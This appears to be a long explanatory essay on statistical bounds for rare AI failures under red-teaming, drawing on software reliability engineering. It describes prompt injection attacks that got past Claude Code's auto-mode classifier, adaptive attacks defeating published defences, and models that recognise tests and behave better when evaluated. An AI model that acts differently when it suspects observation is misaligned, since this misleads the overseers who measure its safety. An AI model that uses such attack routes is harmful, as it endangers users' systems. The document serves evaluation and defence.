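The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimates are the better error for a safety team, but a third of the forecasts still made the model look safer than it was.

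The researchers also ran a smaller test that was closer to real red-teaming. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its runs 75% of the time. But a keyword can appear in a harmless answer, so even this test did not measure harm directly.

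Because only ten points determine the line, one unusual query can change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the example had been 10^(−3) instead of 10^(−4), a line through the same two ranks would put the worst of 100,000 queries at 18% instead of 1.7%. Fitting all ten points reduces this effect but does not remove it. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average worst-query error by 0.7 powers of ten. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error in behavior frequency, but few teams have the resources to repeat their test many times.

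The fitted curves cannot predict new kinds of failure. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. If users connect the model to a tool that no test scenario included, the ten highest scores carry no information about failures with that tool. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past use or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This helps with gradual changes in use, but not with an attacker who invents a new method. The curves for repeated attempts have a similar limit because they are based on the assumption that the attacker does not learn from earlier answers.

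### Forecasts from direct estimates of harm

Angell and colleagues replaced the probability of one fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries does.

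They tested this on their 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each harmful request, using a random 30% to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts matched the results well at several thresholds. But with a random split, almost every request would have had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of the same requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new requests. The set being forecast was also little more than twice the size of the sample, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast to sets up to 900 times as large.

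If the team uses the observed share of queries for F, the formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest estimate in the test, so the team still needs a fitted tail to forecast anything worse.

### Reporting a forecast next to a bound

A report should give forecasts and bounds on separate lines, because a forecast can be wrong even if every run was independent and every label was correct. It should also describe the data behind the forecast, the curve, and how far the forecast goes beyond the data. Feng and colleagues give a confidence interval for SABER based on the uncertainty in α. If α is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, the forecast of 70% has a 95% interval from 62% to 76%. This interval doesn't include the sampling error in the starting figure of 40% or the possibility that the curve has another shape. Showing the forecasts from two or three plausible curves would give readers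 a better idea of how much the shape matters.

The team should also report a backtest, in which it hides some of its data and tries to predict them. With 25 runs per scenario, it can fit the curve to five runs and forecast the success rate at 25. With 400 scenarios, it can fit a line to the ten highest results from 100 scenarios and forecast the worst result from the other 300, keeping variants of one attack on the same side of the split. A successful backtest supports forecasts over a similar range. Feng and colleagues tested forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts, and Biroli tested them over a hundredfold increase. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion goes far beyond both. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at that scale, but in one of their experiments it tended to overestimate risk, more so for longer forecasts.

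The example campaign can't support either kind of forecast, because it has no failures to fit. SABER's best fit would be a failure rate of zero, and its forecast would be zero for any number of attempts. The ten highest observed rates would also be zero, which gives each a score of minus infinity. The team could use importance sampling to get estimates above zero, or borrow α from an older version of the model, but it would have to defend that choice.

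The campaign supports a bound for more attempts if they are independent and identical to those in the test. An attack with 1,000 attempts is 40 batches of 25. The campaign's 95% bound allows up to 0.75% of scenarios in the pool to fail in one batch. The worst case is that every scenario has this chance of failing in each batch, because if the failures came from a few fragile scenarios, later batches would mostly break the same ones. The bound for 1,000 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.9925^40, or 26% of scenarios, compared with SABER's forecast of zero. For 1,000 new scenarios run once each, the 0.75% bound allows a 99.9% chance of at least one failure.

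## Lessons from reliability engineering

Engineers dealt with rare software failures long before language models existed. American aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and a processor for urban trains had to fail less than once per trillion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the aviation target is reasonable. At that rate, a critical system fitted to 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But it is difficult to show that a program meets the target.

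### Demands, profiles and integrity levels

Some safety systems, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, act only when something else goes wrong. Engineers describe such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The red-team equivalent is the average failure rate per run. For software that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft, engineers use failures per hour.

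IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure bound to the highest failure rate each level allows.

| Level | Failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Clean demands needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 29 |
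| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 29,956 |

By rate alone, the example campaign's 0.75% bound would fall in level 2, and the 0.03% bound for independent runs would fall in level 3. But each level also has recommended development methods, so a rate is not enough to claim a level. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the standard also gives no guidance on how confident an assessor should be in the rate.

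A failure rate applies only to a particular operational profile, which is the engineering term for the distribution of inputs a system meets in real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another. If 10% of its work resembled the second benchmark and the rest resembled the first, its overall accuracy would be 87%, but if 90% resembled the second, it would be 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same shift would lower its accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

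### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

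Fixing bugs during testing doesn't lower the failure rate fast enough to reach the aviation target. Butler and Finelli studied a program that failed on 98% of inputs before its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% before its sixth was fixed. Extending that trend, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A red team that patches every failure it finds should expect the same diminishing returns.

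Fast tests of slow systems are an exception. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement would take only 16 days of testing. Tests of a language model can run in parallel, but a popular product handles many requests in parallel too. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a given amount of use takes about three times that amount of testing without a failure. A company that will accept at most one catastrophic failure in ten years of service would need to run tests equivalent to 30 years of its traffic.

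Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with almost no idea of what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, but only a 10% chance of another nine thousand. The result is almost the same for runs instead of hours, if the prior makes every failure rate equally likely. If the example campaign's 10,000 runs were independent, there would be a 50% chance that the next 10,000 were also clean, but only about a 1% chance that the next million were.

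A thousand hours of testing without failure can justify even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure only if the tester thought the odds were nearly even before the test. That belief must come from other evidence.

### How engineers worked around the limit

The guidelines for certifying civil aviation software asked for good development practice and documentation instead of a measured failure rate. Their drafters had concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice alone falls far short of the assurance needed. Even if a company's last ten products had all met an extreme reliability target, someone who began with no opinion of its methods would put the chance that the next one would meet it at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%.

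Britain's nuclear industry instead barred claims that software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues describe a case from the early 1990s, when the shutdown software for the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to meet that figure. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted this figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. An AI developer could similarly require a person to approve large payments, so that the agent needs only a failure rate that testing can support.

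A backup helps less if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the main system. In experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini, separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independent programs would, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Suppose a model and a filter each miss 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss one attack in 10,000. But if all their misses fall in the same hardest tenth of attacks, where each independently misses 10%, both miss one attack in 1,000.

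In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and found its main message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method for judging results could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million at Sizewell B.

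Using probabilities was still controversial. Some respected engineers thought numerical claims about design faults wasted resources and tempted people to delude themselves. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend certification without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that engineers need probabilities even to determine which practices give better assurance. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one in 10,000, and said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

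### Starting from a few stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, adds other evidence to a test without requiring a complete prior. The assessor states only one belief, for example 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. The method then works as follows:

1. Call the stated limit y and the remaining doubt x. Here y is 0.05% and x is 1%.
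2. Consider every prior that agrees with this belief, and choose the one that makes the next failure most likely. Before any testing, this prior puts the 99% exactly at the limit and the 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then y(1 − x) + x, or 1.05%.
3. Add n clean demands. A system that always fails could not have passed them, so the worst prior now puts the doubt at some lower rate z. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure on the next demand is

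[y(1 − y)^n · (1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n · x] / [(1 − y)^n · (1 − x) + (1 − z)^n · x].

4. Choose the z that makes this as large as possible. After 50 clean demands, z is about 2%, and the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0573%.

A system with a failure rate far above 2% would probably have failed during the 50 demands, while one with a much lower rate would be less dangerous. The 50 clean demands reduce the worst case from 1.05% to just above the stated limit of 0.05%, but no number of clean demands can bring it below that limit.

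The example campaign shows how much the result depends on the stated belief. The table uses one run from each of the 400 scenarios, which makes 400 independent clean runs.

| Belief before the test | Worst-case chance that the next run fails, before testing | After 400 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | 50% | 0.17% |
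| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.01% | 10% | 0.02% |

Reducing the confidence from 90% to 50% barely changes the result after the test, but dividing the limit by ten reduces the result by a factor of more than five. A developer could therefore get an impressive result by stating a low limit with modest confidence.

Bishop and colleagues consider the method too conservative in one respect, because after enough clean runs most experts would believe the rate is below the stated limit. One remedy is to state a second, lower limit, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. Another is to assign some probability to the software having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have verified mathematically, but it is much harder to defend for a language model, which can produce almost any text with some small probability.

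Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rely less on a single prior belief by using many priors and reporting the range of results. This makes disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose the priors, and a narrower set makes the results look more certain.

### When the whole test shares a flaw

The calculations above assume that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this assumption with an explicit statement of doubt about it. In their model, each run fails with probability x, and a failure is followed by another with probability λ. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is higher, successes and failures come in streaks. If λ is 1, every run repeats the first outcome, so a system with a failure rate of 10% has a 90% chance of passing every run, no matter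 how many there are.

A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and an assessor's stated limit of one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047%. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the results come in streaks, the bound is 10%, about 2,000 times higher.

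More clean tests can reduce confidence in a system. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while the dangerous system with perfect streaks has a 90% chance. A clean result is therefore evidence that the system is the dangerous one rather than the barely acceptable one, and each further clean test strengthens that evidence.

Such streaks can arise if all the tests are too easy or the judge misses failures. The example campaign's 0.75% bound is based on counting scenarios instead of runs, which accounts for similarity between runs of the same scenario but not for a flaw that affects all 400 scenarios.

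A few failures help here, because if results came in perfect streaks, either every run would fail or none would. After some isolated failures, a long period without any can again raise confidence toward certainty, though it takes many more runs. A red team that has seen no failures can get some of the same reassurance by running its attacks on a weaker model. If some succeed and the judge flags them, the test can at least record a failure.

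Assuming independence is less misleading when the assessor has good reason to think the software may have no faults, because clean tests then cannot reduce confidence in a low failure rate to zero. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% probability that test results come in streaks, that confidence levels off at about 93%.

### The cost of leaving the prior unspecified

Salako and Muhammad (2025) measure how much the shape of the prior can contribute to a claim. They revisit Littlewood and Wright's prediction rule for nuclear software, which requires 4,602 failure-free demands and uses a prior in which every failure rate is equally likely. They keep this prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rates, but assume the worst about how the probability is spread within each range.

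The required number of clean demands then rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. After one failure, the total is between about 52,000 and 63,000, compared with 9,229 under the original rule. Both calculations use the same stated probabilities, so the roughly tenfold difference without failures comes entirely from details of the prior that few assessors could justify.

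With only two ranges of failure rate, a single failure makes the claim impossible. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. This leaves only the upper range, where the worst case is a system that nearly always fails. The predicted chance of future success is then zero, even if the software has handled a million other demands correctly.

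Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss this result as too conservative, because it shows which possibilities the stated beliefs leave open. Their reasoning is valid, but nobody who had seen a million successes would think the system nearly always fails. The zero shows that two ranges are too few to make use of the test. An assessor needs evidence for a middle range, where the software is very reliable but not perfect.

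### Carrying evidence to a new version

Tests of an earlier version can support confidence in a new version that is probably no worse. Salako and Zhao describe several studies that use this kind of argument in conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the old model's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. The reviewer can then be at least 85% sure that the new model's rate is at most 0.01%, because there is at most a 15% chance (5% plus 10%) that either belief is wrong.

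Testers can then update that belief with the new model's own results. After 400 independent clean runs, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run is 0.025%. Without the earlier evidence, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely would give 0.25%. Most of the difference depends on the claim that the new model is no worse, so that claim needs as much scrutiny as the test.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, such a claim is convincing for ordinary products when engineers change one part, test it separately, and understand how it affects the rest, and when each version stays in use long enough to build its own record. They warn that even then, strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it. In some large programs, a fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

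Retraining a language model rarely meets these conditions, because it can change weights throughout the network. Testing both versions on the same scenarios can rule out a large deterioration but not a small increase in rare failures. Fixing every known failure is weak evidence that the new model is no worse, since retraining may have introduced failures the old tests don't cover.

The case is stronger if the model stays the same and the developer adds a filter that can only block its final answers. For a single answer, such a filter cannot create a new harmful output. An agent is more complicated, because blocking one action may lead it to try another.

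### What carries over to language models

Some of the engineers' assumptions are reasonable for a language model. A tester can draw scenarios at random from records of real use and start each one in a fresh session. A judge can label the results, although its errors need the corrections described earlier. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes this approach, treating each response as an independent trial, estimating the chance of failure, and using the estimate to predict the number of failures in sustained use.

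Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues predict the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed, the usual definition of reliability in software engineering. At a success rate of 87% per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 25%. They limit the method to sessions that share no memory. The steps of a long agent task are not independent trials, because an early mistake can affect every later step.

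The assumption of stable software is weaker for language models, which a provider may update every few months, sometimes without notice, whereas reactor software can stay unchanged for years. The operational profile is also harder to establish. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used benchmark dataset sizes in place of real usage, but caution that this is unsuitable for an actual deployment. Even good usage records can become outdated when customers find new tasks for a model.

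The largest difference between a model and reactor protection software is that attackers search for inputs that make the model fail. A low average failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how often those attackers will succeed, so an integrity level based on ordinary use would be a misleading measure of security.

### Numbers and judgments in AI safety cases

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For frontier AI, a safety case with numerical bounds like those for jet engines is still a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative safety as a priority but concludes that the methods of the time could not provide strong assurances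 about frontier systems.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) grades evidence in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while avoiding detection. The review found that the tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because results on those tasks may not hold in deployment, just as a failure rate from one operational profile may not apply to another.

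Verbal grades avoid false precision, but they make it hard to see how much a remaining doubt matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers weigh how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. If they accept a doubt as a residual risk, they leave it out when weighing the rest of the evidence. In Salako and Zhao's example, leaving out a 0.35% doubt about independence would change the bound from 10% to 0.0047%. Reviewers who accept such a doubt should therefore also calculate the result with it included.

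## When attackers or conditions differ from the test

The 0.75% bound for the example campaign covers scenarios, attacks and settings like those the red team used. To apply it to real use, a reviewer has to assume something about how different real use is. Let P(s) be a scenario's share of real use, Q(s) its share of the pool the red team drew from, and p(s) its elicitation probability. If no scenario is more than M times as common in use as in the pool, then

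failure rate in use = Σ P(s) · p(s) ≤ M · Σ Q(s) · p(s) = M × failure rate in the pool.

With M = 10, the bound for real use is 7.5%. But an attacker who finds a weak scenario can use it every time, however rare it was in the pool, so no value of M is safe to assume. Kaur makes the more general point that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

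### The zero result for auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, or against two other Claude models.

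If the 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.42%. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the bound to 4.1%.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well attacks tuned on one model work on others. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Against the newest Claude models without auto mode, they succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent, so the test could hardly show how much protection it adds. The day after Anthropic published the figures, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation.

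A more targeted test followed on August 26. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported an attack that made Opus 5 run his code in auto mode. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger considers the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. With only five runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three successes is wide, from 15% to 95%. But even 15% is about 35 times the 0.42% bound, so chance does not explain the gap.

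The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes Anthropic's reply, which is public only in Rehberger's paraphrase. Anthropic told him that the behavior was intended and that auto mode exists for convenience. The mode's classifier is meant to catch attacks, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it will. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", so it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix.

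### Why both results can be correct

Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Suppose attacks like it made up 1% of the pool that Trajectory Labs drew from, each succeeded in two-thirds of runs, and no other attack in the pool worked. A random set of 72 scenarios would contain none of them 48% of the time, and the test would then record no successful attacks. The average failure rate over the pool would be 0.67%, well under the 4.1% bound, but an attacker who used only that kind of attack would succeed in two-thirds of attempts.

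The pool may also have contained no attack of this kind, in which case no number of runs would have found it. Willison agreed with a reader who argued that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A test of prompt injections could reasonably leave such an attack out. Anthropic's 0.00% was correct for its 72 scenarios, but many readers would have taken it as applying to the product in general.

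### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks favours the defender, who can design around it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, either one of several automated searches or human attackers. More than 500 people attacked defences through an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of the majority of the 12 had found success rates near zero.

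The researchers tested two of the defences on the same benchmark, using both its fixed attacks and an adaptive search. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. More runs of the fixed attacks would have narrowed the error bars around 1% without bringing the estimate closer to 95%.

These rates show whether a determined attacker can get through, not how often attacks succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ample computing power, and they did not study how much effort a real attacker would need to get past each defence. They also tested each defence on its own, so a product that combines several may resist attacks better.

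### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

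The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The published rates also count every unsubmitted attempt as a failed attack, which is probably right for most of them.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Their skill varied, and a small number of them had a disproportionate influence on the results. A team that hired ten of the 464 participants at random could easily have missed the best ones and reported a much lower rate.

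The competition also shows that a test's result depends heavily on where its attacks come from. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. About 0% of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. A red team that tested Opus 4.5 only with attacks developed on Qwen3 VL would have seen few or no successes, even though people had already found dozens of attacks that worked. The auto mode test has a milder form of this weakness because it used attacks developed on a model much more closely related to its targets.

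Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, but a stronger attacker exceeded them. They based the claim on participants being able to see the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. When OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Part of the gap may reflect less human effort against GPT-5.1, which joined the competition only for its last wave.

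The failure rate depends on the route of attack as well as on the attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The second rate is about 75 times the first, so a bound from the chat test would be far too low for a customer who uses the model as an agent.

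### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model than against a safe one. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. One is q₁, the chance that an attack campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and the other is q₀, the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

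(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The last column of the table starts from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Odds multiplied by | Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
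| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

A high success rate on known weak models does not show that an attack is a useful test. The attacks in all four rows break unsafe models 90% of the time, but the one in the last row breaks safe models just as often, perhaps because the judge counts harmless answers as successes. When that attack fails, the failure is due to luck and is no evidence that the model is safe.

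The formula applies to whole campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, not 100. To repeat it independently, the team has to start again with another operator who knows nothing of the first attempt. Kaur warns that counting the prompts separately is the easiest way to misuse the measure in the evaluator's favor.

Willison describes a 2026 public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded. If the emails were independent attempts of equal quality, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. But nobody tested the same people against a weaker assistant, so q₁ is unknown. The result could mean that the assistant was very robust or that few participants were skilled at this kind of attack.

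### Planting weaknesses

A team can measure q₁ by attacking a model it knows to be unsafe. It might switch off a safeguard, undo part of the safety training, or train the model to misbehave in certain situations, then see how often the red team finds the problem without being told what it is. Kaur calls this a positive control and observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the flaws.

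Suppose the red team in the example campaign makes 20 copies of the model, each with a different planted weakness, and its 400 scenarios expose 12 of them. If the campaign never reports a failure on a safe model, q₁ is about 60% and q₀ is 0. The clean result on the real model reduces the odds of a weakness like the planted ones by a factor of 2.5, so a 50% probability of such a weakness would fall to 29%. With only 20 copies, q₁ could be as low as 39% at 95% confidence, which would make the factor less than 1.7. The 10,000 runs support a low bound for the red team's own pool of scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence about weaknesses outside it.

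The other probability, q₀, is harder to measure because measuring it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when there is no good estimate, since this can only understate the evidence.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human review by having 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If we put both groups' approval rates into Kaur's formula, a person's approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, so it is almost no evidence that the command is safe. However, the testers had none of their own files at stake and may have been less careful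 than developers working on their own projects.

The 11% that auto mode let through is consistent with the zero from Trajectory Labs, because the planted test sent the dangerous command straight to the classifier, while an attacker in the Trajectory Labs test first had to get the model to attempt something harmful. People can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of, so a red team that finds all 20 planted weaknesses might still miss the next attack like Rehberger's.

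### Models that recognize tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognizes tests at significant rates and does not always mention this in its written reasoning. Searching the reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss some cases.

Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how its behavior changed. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger but still modest.

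This suggests that the tests made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is in real use. Anthropic also offers a more favorable explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, so the same suspicion could protect it against real attackers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also understate the effect of recognizing a test, because the intervention mainly reduced stated recognition and had much less influence on unstated recognition.

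More runs do not solve this problem. Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and never fails when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 95% of the test scenarios, it fails in 0.05% of test runs. A million runs would measure that rate precisely, but it would still be a twentieth of the real one. If the model in the example campaign recognized 90% of the 400 scenarios, only the other 40 would provide evidence about its behavior in real use. The 0.75% bound would rise to 7.2%, assuming the recognized scenarios were no more dangerous than the rest. If it recognized all 400, the campaign would put no bound on its failure rate in real use.

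Kaur reaches the same conclusion using information theory. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows one cautious policy throughout, every run is an observation of that policy. Together, the runs can't reveal more about the model than the choice of policy does, and an unsafe model may follow the same policy as a safe one. Test detection also biases positive controls. A weakened model that doesn't detect tests will fail more readily than a target that does, so the measured q₁ will be too high.

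### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use attackers whose methods the developer has not seen. Apollo Research tested auto mode's classifier this way by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the second set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to about 7.8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

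A held-out set loses its value once developers train on it, so Gray Swan, which ran the competition, keeps part of its attacks private. The held-out set is also a sample of attacks from one source. The sample size for a claim about new attackers is the number of attackers tested, just as the sample size for a claim about new scenarios is the number of scenarios. If ten independently chosen attackers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed is 26%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 attackers who all fail, and even then the result applies only to the kind of people the team can recruit.

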